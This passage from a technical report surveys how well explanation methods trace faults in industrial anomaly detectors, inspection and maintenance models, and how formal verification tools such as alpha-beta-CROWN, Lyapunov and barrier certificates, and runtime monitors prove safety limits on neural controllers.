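Timing accounts for much of the difference. In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the GRU's alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had drifted in response. An explanation that ranked those other signals first would describe the alarm faithfully and still send the operator to the wrong device. So a known-cause test measures the detector and the explanation together, and a poor score doesn't show which one caused it.

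Very early alarms cause the opposite problem, because most of the network's input still shows normal operation. Attribution usually worked best when the CNN detected a fault between 50 and 100 time steps, but only ten of its 103 detections fell in that range. Of the rest, 52 came within the first 50 steps and 41 came after 100 steps or more.

Fung and colleagues repeated the analysis with an input window that began exactly when the manipulation did. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM, and it now outperformed the baseline in all three cases. Engineers don't know the starting time during an attack, but they can look for it afterwards in the plant's stored records. LEMNA also ranked the manipulations that the CNN had missed about as well as those the CNN had detected, so it may help engineers investigate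 damage that never set off an alarm.

The type of device mattered as well. With the CNN and the ideal timing, the average ranks were:

| Manipulated device | Baseline | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| Actuator with fixed states, such as on and off | 0.330 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

The result in the last row is probably because the methods treat an on/off state as an ordinary number. A saliency map, for instance, depends on the effect of a tiny change in an input, but a valve recorded as 0 or 1 never moves to 0.99. This weakness matters in a plant, where a single valve in the wrong state can overfill a tank.

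Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones, and attacks on several devices at once were harder than attacks on one. LEMNA's average rank with the CNN was 0.070 for single manipulations and 0.252 for combined ones. The number of devices may not explain the whole gap, because all the simulated faults involved a single device and the combined attacks all came from the two water plants. In an extra test on five simulated cases, the team replaced a sudden false reading with one that gradually reached the same value. The CNN took about 20 minutes to detect it instead of three, and LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.117 to 0.551, which is no better than a random order.

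### Why small studies looked better, and what combining methods adds

Before this test, the published evidence was encouraging but limited. One study of a CNN on SWaT traced eight of ten attacks to the right place, but it allowed up to four suspects per attack, and Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in the data set. Even if the ten were a random sample, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. A second study, which used SHAP, tested only two attacks. The public data sets also consist mostly of large, constant manipulations, which are the easiest to trace.

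Because the methods fail in different situations, it makes sense to combine them. Fung and colleagues scaled three scores to a common range: the prediction error e, the saliency map s and LEMNA's score l. They then added them up differently for the two kinds of device:

score of a sensor = e + s + l

score of an actuator = e + β · (s + l)

A β above 1 gives the two attribution methods more weight for actuators, where raw errors do badly. Values between 1.5 and 3.25 worked best, depending on the plant and the timing. The combination had a better average rank than any single method at most time steps, and it did best with β at 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The team seems to have picked these settings on the same attacks it used to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller at another plant. A plain average without the extra weight also outperformed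 the single methods, so some of the gain is probably real.

### Later tests on the same plants

Later researchers have tried to use the connections between devices. In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the detector. The model has one term for each signal and one for each pair of signals. In SWaT attacks on several devices at once, this method ranked a manipulated device first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP and LEMNA. The detector caught only eight of these attacks, so one or two could account for the difference. Across all SWaT attacks, SHAP had the better average rank (0.29, compared with 0.34 for the new method), and every method ranked the right device first less than 7% of the time.

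On WADI, the other water plant, SHAP ranked the right device first in 71% of single-device attacks. This figure leaves out combined attacks, but they were a minority on SWaT too, so they can't explain the difference between 6% on SWaT and 71% on WADI. Accuracy at one plant is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at another, and buyers need to test the method on faults from their own plant.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into the detector. The network learns how strongly each device's signal depends on every other device's, and when it raises an alarm, it draws the strongest links as arrows on a diagram of the plant. It raised alarms for 20 of the 41 attacks on SWaT. The team judged that 15 of these alarms pointed to the right place and that 12 came with correct or partly correct causal links. These results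 look far better than those for the rankings above, but they were scored by a looser standard, which counted an alarm as correct if any device it named was the source or one directly affected by it. The team also graded the links itself, though it described its members as non-experts in water treatment. When a fault spread through the plant, the network often missed the true source, as the earlier detectors had.

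Without information about the plant's layout, the network tended to link pumps and valves that behaved alike, even when they were far apart and had no causal connection. These links disappeared once the team provided a rough map of which devices belong together. The resulting diagram is easier to use, but it is weaker evidence that the network has learned how the plant works, because the team supplied some of that knowledge.

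The explanations were more valuable as a check on the detector. A version given only summaries of network traffic detected nine attacks, but its alarms consistently listed the wrong controllers, so Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had found the attacks by chance.

The usual test score would not have been a reliable guide either. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faulty cases that the model finds:

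F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct alarms, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. On SWaT, researchers usually count time windows instead of attacks, and one long attack supplies more than 40% of the windows that fall within attacks. A simple detector scored 0.72 while finding five attacks. The new network found 15 with a score of 0.77, and then 20 with a score of 0.03 after the team changed the rule for raising an alarm. The new rule responds to sudden rises in the error, so it may sound only once during a long attack. That may be all an operator needs, but the F1 score counts the remaining windows as misses.

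### An inspection model that relied on image noise

Models can succeed for bad reasons, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in product inspection. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

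Defects are rare and varied, so developers often train an inspection model only on images of good products and have it flag anything that looks different. The team studied a very simple model of this type. It compares each new image x, pixel by pixel, with the images u of good products, and its anomaly score is roughly the squared distance ‖x − u‖² to the nearest ones. The model classifies a product as defective if its score exceeds a threshold. On five categories from a public collection of product images (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), the model had an average F1 score of 0.92 and missed 4% of the defective products.

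To explain a score, the team first divided it among the pixels. Most of it came from the defect, as it should, but a noticeable part came from the background. They then divided the score by spatial frequency as well. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from one pixel to the next. If v₁, v₂ and so on are these patterns, then

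‖x − u‖² = Σ_k [ v_k · (x − u) ]²

so each pattern's share of the distance is exact. The unexplained background part turned out to lie mostly in the finest patterns, which is where pixel-level noise shows up. The model was adding up small differences all over the image that had nothing to do with defects.

The team could not detect this from the test score, because the test images had gone through the same processing as the training images and contained the same kind of noise. So they changed how the photographs were shrunk. The original software kept some pixels and dropped the rest, which leaves jagged, noisy detail. With a better method that smooths the image as it shrinks it, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

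Better images can make the model worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose noise adds 80 to every product's score, a defect adds another 30, and products scoring above 100 fail. Good products score 80 and pass, while defective ones score 110 and fail. If smoothing halves the noise, the scores drop to 40 and 70, and every product passes, including the defective ones. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the team's institute in Berlin, also says that an anomaly detector can fail when noise decreases as well as when it increases. A plant could run into this problem by updating an image library or buying a better camera, changes that few engineers would treat as a risk to inspection.

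Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the model by slightly blurring every image before the model processes it. The F1 score rose to 0.94 with the original resizing and was 0.93 with the new one. They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pre-trained network. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the resizing changed. With blurring, it scored 0.97 with the original resizing and 0.96 with the new one.

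The five categories, out of 15 in the collection, were ones where the simple model already did well, and the change in resizing was simulated. Blurring also removes real detail, so it might hide the defects on a product with hairline cracks. Recalculating the threshold on a few newly processed images might have recovered some of the loss too, although the model would still have been measuring noise. An engineer could have found the fault without an explanation by rerunning the test set with different resizing, lighting and cameras, but there are many such changes to try, and the explanation showed which one was likely to matter.

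### Maintenance models and leaking test data

The standard test for models that predict remaining life is C-MAPSS, a NASA data set of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. Its simplest part has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, each with 21 sensor channels, and the fault is always wear in the high-pressure compressor. Knowing the true cause helps less here than in the water plants, because compressor wear changes several temperatures, pressures and speeds together, and many rankings of those sensors are defensible.

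Some errors are still easy to catch. Several of the 21 channels never change in that part of the data, so a SHAP chart that assigns them any importance must contain a mistake. An explanation that assigned most of the importance to channels with little connection to the compressor would also be worth investigating.

As with the compressor controller, SHAP and gradients can disagree on this data without either being wrong. A new engine shows no signs of wear, so developers usually cap the target, often at around 125 flights, and train the model to predict 125 for any engine with at least that many flights left. Suppose the average prediction is 80. For a healthy engine, the SHAP scores must add up to 45, the difference between its prediction and the average, so some sensors will get large scores. The gradients will be close to zero for every sensor, because a small change in any reading leaves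 the prediction at 125. A maintenance planner who sees only the two bar charts couldn't tell why they differ.

A common way to choose between explanation methods is to replace the readings of each method's top-ranked sensor with typical ones and measure how much the model's prediction changes. This tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether the model is right about the engine. An explanation could pass even if the model relied on an accidental pattern in the simulator.

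Accidental patterns are a well-known problem in bearing-fault data. The most widely used dataset comes from Case Western Reserve University, where engineers cut small pits into bearings, installed them in a motor and recorded the vibration at four loads. Developers typically split each recording into short windows, shuffle them, and use perhaps 80% for training and 20% for testing. If neighbouring windows overlap, each test window shares part of its signal with the windows on either side. The chance that both of these are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of the test windows contain some signal that the model has trained on. This is called leakage, and it inflates test scores.

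Cutting the windows without overlap does not solve the problem, because the training and test windows still come from the same bearing in the same mounting. Separating the loads does not solve it either, because in the common ten-class version of the task, each combination of fault location and size comes from one physical bearing. A model can then score close to 100% by learning to recognise ten individual bearings, and the score does not show whether it would recognise the same fault in another bearing. A fairer test keeps all the recordings of a bearing in either the training set or the test set. With this data, that means asking the model only for the location of the fault and testing it on a pit size it has never seen. Remaining-life models also need all the windows from one engine kept in the same set.

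Bearings also offer an unusually good way to check an explanation, because the geometry determines how often a damaged spot gets hit. For a pit in the fixed outer ring, the rate is

f = (n/2) · r · (1 − d/D)

where n is the number of balls, r is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball and D is the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres run (assuming that the balls press straight outwards). With nine balls, 30 turns per second and a d/D of 0.2, the balls strike the pit 108 times a second. Each strike makes the metal ring at a much higher pitch, so engineers look for a rhythm of 108 per second in the strength of the ringing. If an explanation shows that a model responds to that rhythm, the model has probably learned something about the fault. If the model instead responds to a steady hum that doesn't depend on the shaft speed, it may have learned to recognise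 the test rig.

### Engineers choosing what to fix

The best field evidence that explanations can improve a manufacturing process comes from *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022), a study with Hitachi ABB at its high-power semiconductor factory in Switzerland. A transistor chip there passes through 200 processes before the final electrical test, and chips that fail are scrapped. The company wanted to know which processes caused the losses.

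The team had records of 1,197 production batches, about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch. Simple statistics revealed little, since only one measurement had a correlation above 0.25 with the yield, the share of chips that pass. The team trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the yield and calculated the SHAP score φ of every measurement in every batch. They then gave each process k an importance:

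importance of process k = Σ_j (average size of φ_j over all batches)

where j runs through the measurements that belong to the process. The formula ignores the sign of the scores, so a measurement that raises the yield in some batches and lowers it in others still counts. It also means that a process with hundreds of measurements can collect a high total from small, meaningless scores, especially with three times as many measurements as batches.

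Hitachi ABB agreed to try changes in two processes. Its engineers listed the possible changes for each, such as sending wafers through a different machine, and the team picked those associated with the highest SHAP scores in past batches. In the field experiment, they reduced yield loss by 21.7% relative to the historical average, which would lower a 10% loss to about 8%. The company later used the method on a different chip and cut yield loss by 51.3%.

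SHAP scores describe what a model has learned from past records, and a measurement can be correlated with low yield without causing it. Changing the process and measuring the result, as this experiment did, is a much stronger test of causation. But the experiment tested the changes and didn't compare engineers who had SHAP scores with engineers who had the same time and budget without them. Some of the improvement might have come from giving two processes close attention. However, Senoner and colleagues report that traditional methods can miss important causes of quality loss, which makes it less likely that the engineers would have found the same changes without the scores.

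### Inspectors and wrong advice

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that does isolate the effect of explanations, run by a team that included the same three researchers. Workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from an AI model. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting where the model detected a possible defect. The results cover 48 workers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience.

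The team ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

| Measure (%) | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
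| Correct advice followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The factory heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good items and on faulty ones, by 7.7 percentage points. Workers with and without heatmaps took about five seconds per image. They would have reached 95.6% by always following the model. Workers who saw only the model's score did clearly worse than that, while nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better.

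The main problem in this factory was that workers trusted the model too little, though people often worry about the opposite. Judging from its accuracy, the model was wrong on five of the 200 images, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Workers who saw only the model's score overruled about 13 of its 195 correct judgements, while those who saw heatmaps overruled about three. On the five wrong judgements, the heatmap group did better by only half an image per worker. That difference was statistically significant, but five images are limited evidence of how people handle bad advice.

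Radiologists who saw heatmaps followed the X-ray model's correct advice more often, but they also overruled its wrong advice less often (50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% without heatmaps). This second difference may be chance, because the model was wrong on only five images and the paper reports no significance test for it. It is still a warning, because overall accuracy improved in the same experiment. In a safety task where a few wrong answers cause most of the harm, an explanation could raise average accuracy and also make the worst cases more likely.

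Heatmaps may work better for circuit boards than for lung images because a worker can compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board and see at once whether something is missing, while a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the experts. They had expected explanations to help because experts can check the model's reasoning against what they know, but much of the benefit seems to have come from showing people where to look. That is useful on an inspection line, but it isn't evidence that a bar chart of SHAP scores would help someone judge a controller's commands.

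Defects were also far more common than in ordinary production, at 14% of the images, and nobody saw a deliberately misleading heatmap. In an earlier study mentioned in the paper, some participants did see biased explanations, and the gain in accuracy was only 1.5 points. A factory that wants to know how its inspectors handle bad advice should test them with many more than five wrong judgements, some with a convincing heatmap in the wrong place.

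### What control-room staff want from an explanation

There is much less evidence about people who run plants. Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, mostly in security and engineering roles. Participants rated hypothetical lists of suspect devices for a plant with 34 signals, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten that omitted the device at fault 5% of the time scored 4.29. When the list omitted it 40% of the time, which is closer to what simple error rankings achieve, the rating fell to 1.57, below the 2.43 for a list of all 34 signals. False alarms had already sent some participants on "wild goose chases".

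The ratings may depend on how the survey presented the choices. Participants rated a 10% chance of leaving out the culprit 4.14 when it was the best of three options for a list of five, but 3.14 when it was the middle option for a list of 20. They may have preferred the shorter list, or judged each option against the others offered for the same list length.

Many plants train their operators on a simulator. An auditor could use it to test whether explanations help operators find faults sooner, which ratings of imaginary lists can't show. Half the operators would get the explanations and half would get only the alarms. The auditor would then introduce faults with known causes, including some for which the explanation is wrong, and record how long each operator takes to reach the right device and how often they shut off the wrong one.

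## Proving limits on what a neural controller can do

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, whereas a SHAP chart or an operator trial covers only the cases someone chose to examine. An engineer specifies the range and a property the network must have, and adds equations for the plant if the property also concerns the plant. A program called a verifier then proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

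### Writing the property

A property links a condition on the inputs to a condition on the outputs. The oldest benchmark in the field is a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the network. One of them, quoted in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

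For a distillation column, a property to prove might be that for every tray temperature from 60°C to 90°C and every pressure from 1 to 1.5 bar, the network outputs a steam command of at most 70% and a reflux command of at least 20%. If these ranges cover only normal operation, the proof doesn't apply to emergencies. Very wide ranges include combinations of temperature and pressure that the column can never reach, and the verifier may return one of those as a counterexample.

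Most verifiers read the property in a format called VNN-LIB, which can only be used to ask whether an example exists. To prove the column property, the engineer therefore has to describe a violation, "more than 70% steam or less than 20% reflux", and have the verifier show that no example exists. An engineer who writes "and" instead of "or" may get a false proof, because the verifier will ignore every state that breaks only one of the limits. An auditor should read the file itself, because it may be wrong even when the supplier's report states the property correctly.

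### Two neurons worked by hand

Take a heater controlled by a network with two neurons:

u = ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1)

Here e is how many degrees a tank is below its target, u is the heating power in kilowatts, and ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 1.5 when e is between 0 and 2.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges forward through the network. ReLU(e) lies between 0 and 2. Since e − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(e − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid, but they can't prove the property because the upper bound combines two values that can't occur together: ReLU(e) = 2 requires e = 2, while ReLU(e − 1) = 0 requires e to be at most 1.

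The engineer can get the exact answer by splitting the range at e = 1 and keeping the formulas in terms of e:

| Range of e | ReLU(e) | ReLU(e − 1) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | e | 0 | e, so between 0 and 1 |
| 1 to 2 | e | e − 1 | e − (e − 1) = 1 |

The true range of u is 0 to 1, so the property holds with a margin. Splitting the input range in half would not have been enough to prove it with plain intervals. That method treats the two neurons as unrelated, so the upper half still gives a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2. Smaller pieces tighten the bound, but slowly. A piece of width w above e = 1 gives an upper bound of 1 + w, so proving that u never exceeds 1.01 would take 100 pieces.

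### How alpha-beta-CROWN handles larger networks

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN automates both steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use it on controllers. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number h, then

α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h · (z − l) / (h − l)

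for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z can't change sign, the neuron is already a straight line and there is no error. The program starts at the output and works backwards, replacing neurons with lines until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons that raise the output and the lower line for neurons that reduce it.

In the heater network, the first neuron is exact because e is never negative. The second reduces u, so its lower line applies:

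u ≤ e − α · (e − 1)

The right-hand side is largest at e = 2, where it equals 2 − α. With α = 0, this bound is no better than the interval method's. With α = 1, it proves that u is at most 1, without any splitting. An option called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

In a network with hundreds of neurons, the gaps between the lines and the true curves add up, and even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. The program then uses branch-and-bound, in which it cuts the input range in two, calculates a bound for each half, discards any half for which the property is proved, and cuts the rest again. The bounds tighten because the neurons behave more like straight lines over a smaller range. One way to choose which input to cut is to multiply the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current bound and pick the input with the largest product. A graphics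 processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

Li and colleagues describe the usual order of steps. The program first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points, because finding one ends the job quickly. If that fails, it computes bounds in a single pass, and if those are inconclusive, it uses branch-and-bound. It reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and stops after 360 seconds by default.

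A counterexample is a specific input, so an engineer can run it through the network and check it within seconds. It may reveal a real fault, or it may describe a state the plant can't reach. "Unknown" is harder to interpret, since the property may be true but the computed bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be false in a small region the search missed. An auditor has to treat the property as unproved. Suppliers can often turn "unknown" into "verified" by narrowing the input range, but this proves a different property, and the plant needs some other protection outside the new range.

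### Three properties of the controller and plant together

A limit on heating power doesn't show what the temperature will do. For that, the engineer needs a model of the plant. Suppose each kilowatt warms the tank by half a degree per time step, so that

next e = e − 0.5 · u

More generally, if input u moves the plant from state x to f(x, u) and the policy π chooses u, then the plant under that policy moves from x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)).

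A reachable set contains every state the system can be in after a given number of steps. The calculation starts from a set X₀ of possible starting states and finds a set X₁ that contains g(x) for every x in X₀, then repeats this from X₁. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that many steps. In the tank, a shortfall between 0 and 2 degrees becomes 0 to 1.5, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 0.5. A cruder calculation that uses only the separate ranges of e and u gives −0.5 to 2, then −1 to 2, then −1.5 to 2, which wrongly suggests that the tank may overheat. Tools limit this growth by splitting the sets or by treating several steps as one calculation, but both methods take longer.

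A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee for all later times. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x)

The condition must hold throughout a region that the system can't leave. For the tank, V = e satisfies it on the range 0 to 2. Each step halves the shortfall if it is below 1 degree, and otherwise removes half a degree, which is at least a quarter of the shortfall. So κ is 0.25, and after n steps the shortfall is at most 2 × 0.75ⁿ, or about 0.11 degrees after ten steps.

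In problems with several variables, the region where V shrinks usually has a curved edge, but alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only box-shaped ranges. V often fails to shrink in the corners of a box around the region, so Li and colleagues use the verifier to prove that, for every state in the box, either V is above a chosen level, which puts the state outside the region, or V shrinks and the next state is still in the box. For models in continuous time, they also leave out a small area around the target, so the proof shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it settles exactly there.

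A barrier function proves that the system never enters an unsafe region. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a function B. It must be zero or positive in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. And wherever B is zero or positive, it must not fall too fast. In a simple case, this last condition is

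rate of change of B ≥ −c · B

for some positive c. Suppose the liquid in the base of a column must stay below 4 metres. With B = 4 − level and c = 0.1 per minute, the level may rise by at most 10 cm a minute when it is at 3 metres, 1 cm a minute at 3.9 metres, and not at all at 4 metres. A controller that drained the column would also pass, since a barrier function shows only that the level stays below the limit. The engineer would need a second barrier for the lower limit, or a Lyapunov function for the target level.

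### Training a controller together with its certificate

V and B are called certificates, because anyone who checks the conditions on them has established the property. For the tank, V = e was an easy guess. For a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, nobody may be able to guess a suitable function, so developers train a second network to serve as the certificate. They usually do this in a loop:

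1. Train the controller and certificate on sampled states, with a penalty for each violation of the conditions.
2. Run a verifier over the whole range.
3. If it finds a violation, add that state to the training data and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when the verifier proves the conditions or the time runs out.

If the loop never succeeds, the controller may still be safe, because the problem may be with the certificate. Li and colleagues add that this method typically needs specially designed starting weights and may produce networks that are hard to verify.

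They prefer certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds during training. Suppose the condition is F(x) > 0, and bᵢ is the verifier's lower bound for F on piece i of the range. Training then reduces the average of max(0, −bᵢ), which reaches zero when no piece has a negative bound. The program splits any piece whose bound stays negative. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a type of drone, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Either method changes the controller, so the developer has to plan for the proof before training. An auditor who receives a finished network can still look for a certificate, but there may not be one in a convenient form.

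### Checking a certificate while the plant runs

Checking a certificate over every possible state takes a lot of computation, and a plant visits only a small part of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation. At each step, their monitor calculates a region containing every state the plant could reach in the near future, given the limits on its commands, and checks the certificate only where it matters for that region. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller's weights. If the certificate's conditions fail, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a fallback controller.

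The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The team compared the monitor with an ordinary proof over the whole range, using certificates of four sizes and 323 random starting states:

| Certificate network | Proof over the whole range | Violations found looking 40 steps ahead | Violations found looking 200 steps ahead |
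|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after two hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Violation found in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The last two rows show that a faulty certificate can still be valid in the part of the range the satellite is about to enter. The monitor's results also depend heavily on how far ahead it checks. At 40 steps, or four seconds, it found almost nothing wrong with two certificates that failed in about half the runs at 20 seconds.

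The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the guarantee requires every check to finish before the next measurement arrives, which an average doesn't establish. In a process plant, a controller that acts every three minutes leaves plenty of time for a slow check. But the monitor has to predict far enough ahead for operators or a fallback controller to bring the plant to a safe state, which may take hours in a large column. Predicting further ahead enlarges the predicted region and produces more false warnings.

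### How large a system the tools can handle

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, report run times for three standard benchmarks. Their baseline is forward analysis, which calculates the set of states the system can reach from its starting states. Their method, FABRIC, uses forward analysis for most of the period and works backwards for the last few steps. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, FABRIC calculates which states could lead there and checks that the forward set contains none of them. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it checks that the forward set lies entirely within a set of states that are certain to get there.

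| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Forward analysis (both properties) | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe region | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 × 50 to 3 × 200 | 2 s | 2–3 s | 6–9 s | 10–17 s |
| Car | 4 | 1 × 250 to 1 × 1,000 | 10 s | 19–49 min | 4–7 min | 4–6 min |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 × 32 to 3 × 128 | 1 s | 97–120 min | 58–70 min | 122–178 min |

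FABRIC helps most with the car, where proving both properties takes less than half as long as before. For the aircraft, proving both takes up to twice as long. The number of neurons doesn't predict proof time well. The proof for the largest cart network, which has 600 neurons, took three seconds, while the proof for the largest aircraft network, which has 384, took two hours to cover one second of flight. The number of state variables and the form of the plant's equations matter at least as much. The proofs also start from small regions. For example, the car's starting position varied by 0.05 units in each direction, in an area 24 units wide.

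VNN-COMP, one of two annual competitions that track progress, covers properties of networks. The organisers run all the tools on standard cloud hardware, with settings supplied by the tools' developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An engineer without that expertise may get slower results. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

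ARCH-COMP has a category for neural networks that control a modelled plant, which is closer to what an auditor needs. In 2026, four tools attempted the category's 12 benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year, including on the cart. According to the instructions for *ARCH2025 AINNCS*, the package from entrant JuliaReach, its full set of 2025 benchmarks takes no more than two hours to run.

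The examples in these studies are mostly vehicles and spacecraft, but the method could also apply to a simple reactor. A basic model of a stirred tank has two state variables, concentration and temperature, and its reaction rate depends on temperature through an exponential. Alpha-beta-CROWN supports exponentials, products and quotients, so it can handle such a model. Braniff and Tian's reactor policy would be a good candidate, since they did not prove that it stays stable after training. A distillation column would be much harder, because a model that tracks the composition on each of 30 trays has at least 30 state variables, five times as many as the aircraft, and the proof would have to cover hours of operation.

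### A maintenance model from the aircraft industry

Engineers can also verify models that only make forecasts, which requires no plant model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied whether formal methods could help assure machine learning in aircraft, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports the results. The industrial example was a model that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment, according to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023). Collins also wanted formal methods to become an accepted way of meeting certification objectives.

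Robustness and monotonicity are suitable properties to verify for a model like this. A robustness property might require the forecast to change by at most five flights if every vibration reading changes by at most 1%. Monotonicity means that if a measure of wear increases and everything else stays the same, the forecast must not increase. This is awkward to check because it compares two runs of the same network, and VNN-LIB describes only one network with one set of inputs. Engineers can get around this by joining two copies into a single larger network, but that network takes longer to verify.

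Neither property shows that the forecasts are right. A model that always predicts 100 flights is perfectly robust and never violates monotonicity.

Collins has also presented a way to prove accuracy, in a session on the website of MathWorks, which sells engineering software. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. It is meant for networks that approximate a function with a few inputs in a known range, such as a table of engine settings. A remaining-life model usually has far more inputs. With 14 sensors and 30 time steps, there are 420, so even halving each range once would give 2⁴²⁰ regions. There is also no known function to compare the forecasts with, because nobody can calculate an engine's true remaining life from its sensor readings.

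### What a proof leaves open

A proof about the controller and plant together is only as reliable as the plant model. The tank proof assumed that a kilowatt warms the tank by half a degree per step. If the real figure is 1.5 degrees, a tank that starts 1 degree too cold will be half a degree too hot one step later, and this controller cannot cool it.

An engineer can allow for some of this by giving the verifier a range of values. If a kilowatt warms the tank by between 0.4 and 0.6 degrees, the shortfall still shrinks by at least 20% per step. The method can also allow for disturbances. If extra heat loss cools the tank by up to 0.1 degrees at each step, the original proof still shows that the shortfall eventually stays at about 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 degrees or less.

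These allowances cover only the errors somebody thought of. Suppose the heater responds to each command one step late. Starting with a shortfall of 1 degree and the heater at 1 kilowatt, the shortfall goes to 0.5, then 0, then −0.25, so the tank overheats. No value between 0.4 and 0.6 would have revealed this, because the model includes no delay. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a project on removing space debris with a robotic arm, where some requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation but tests with physical hardware revealed limitations. The Darmstadt heating trial had the same problem, despite its calibrated simulator.

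A proof can also be correct for a property that is incomplete or wrong. The printed specification for the car in Akinwande and colleagues' study gives an operating range of −1 to 1 for speed, but a starting speed of 1.5 to 1.51. As printed, the starting states lie outside the range the proof is supposed to cover, though this is probably a misprint and the program may use other numbers. An auditor can catch such errors by checking that a few ordinary plant states fall within the specification file's limits.

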